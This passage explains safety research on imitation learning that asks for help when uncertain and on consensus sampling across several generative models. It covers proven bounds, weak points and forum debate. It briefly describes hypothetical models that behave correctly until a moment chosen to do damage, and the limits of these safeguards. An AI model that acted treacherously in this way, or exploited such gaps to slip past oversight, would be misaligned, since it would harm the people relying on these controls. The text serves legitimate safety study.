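The proven guarantees are much weaker than this performance. The paper bounds the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking, so questions become rarer but may never stop. If all demonstrators in the example have equal prior weight, the bound is about 2 · 10⁵⁰. The paper also bounds how likely a bad event can become when the imitator acts in the demonstrator's place. Over the 32,768 steps, this second bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about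 e^(−6 · 10¹⁹).

Some of this weakness is unavoidable. In a forum discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter described a case in which each wrong hypothesis disagrees with the truth about a single decision. Each question then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. The commenter guessed that w could be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a human demonstrator.

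The post's author conceded that the proven bound is worse still, but considered the case far-fetched. Usually a single observation would eliminate perhaps half of the hypotheses, so the number of questions would grow only with log(1/w). Eventually the remaining rivals would be hypotheses that behave correctly until a moment chosen to do damage, and the number of questions would depend on the ratio of their combined weight to the weight of the truth. Another commenter sketched an algorithm for predictable demonstrators that asks roughly that ratio plus a logarithm of questions. Someone replied that there was a significant probability of the ratio being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and that many such systems might stop and wait for help at the same moment.

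The method also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. Setting α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on how to get one. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. An ensemble of models might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis.

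A more practical relative is the algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). It draws a candidate output from one of k models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections it returns nothing. In each round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of its s lowest probabilities, which is at most its average probability under any s of the models. The harm rate is therefore at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. With five models, three of which cause a harm once in a million outputs, s = 3 and R = 10 keep the rate to at most 10 in a million, however bad the other two are.

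*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls this partial control and proposes excluding models that the sampling process identifies as unsafe. Both versions work only if some of the models are safe in the situation at hand. Imitators trained on the same data may all give weight to the same simple behaviour in a new situation, in which case their agreement would provide little protection.

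Staying close to demonstrators also limits what a system can achieve. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader argued that wherever past rewards can guide a system, past examples of normal behaviour probably can too. Another replied that reward can guide a system further, since people can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if they would not take the intermediate steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may also limit superhuman ability, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".
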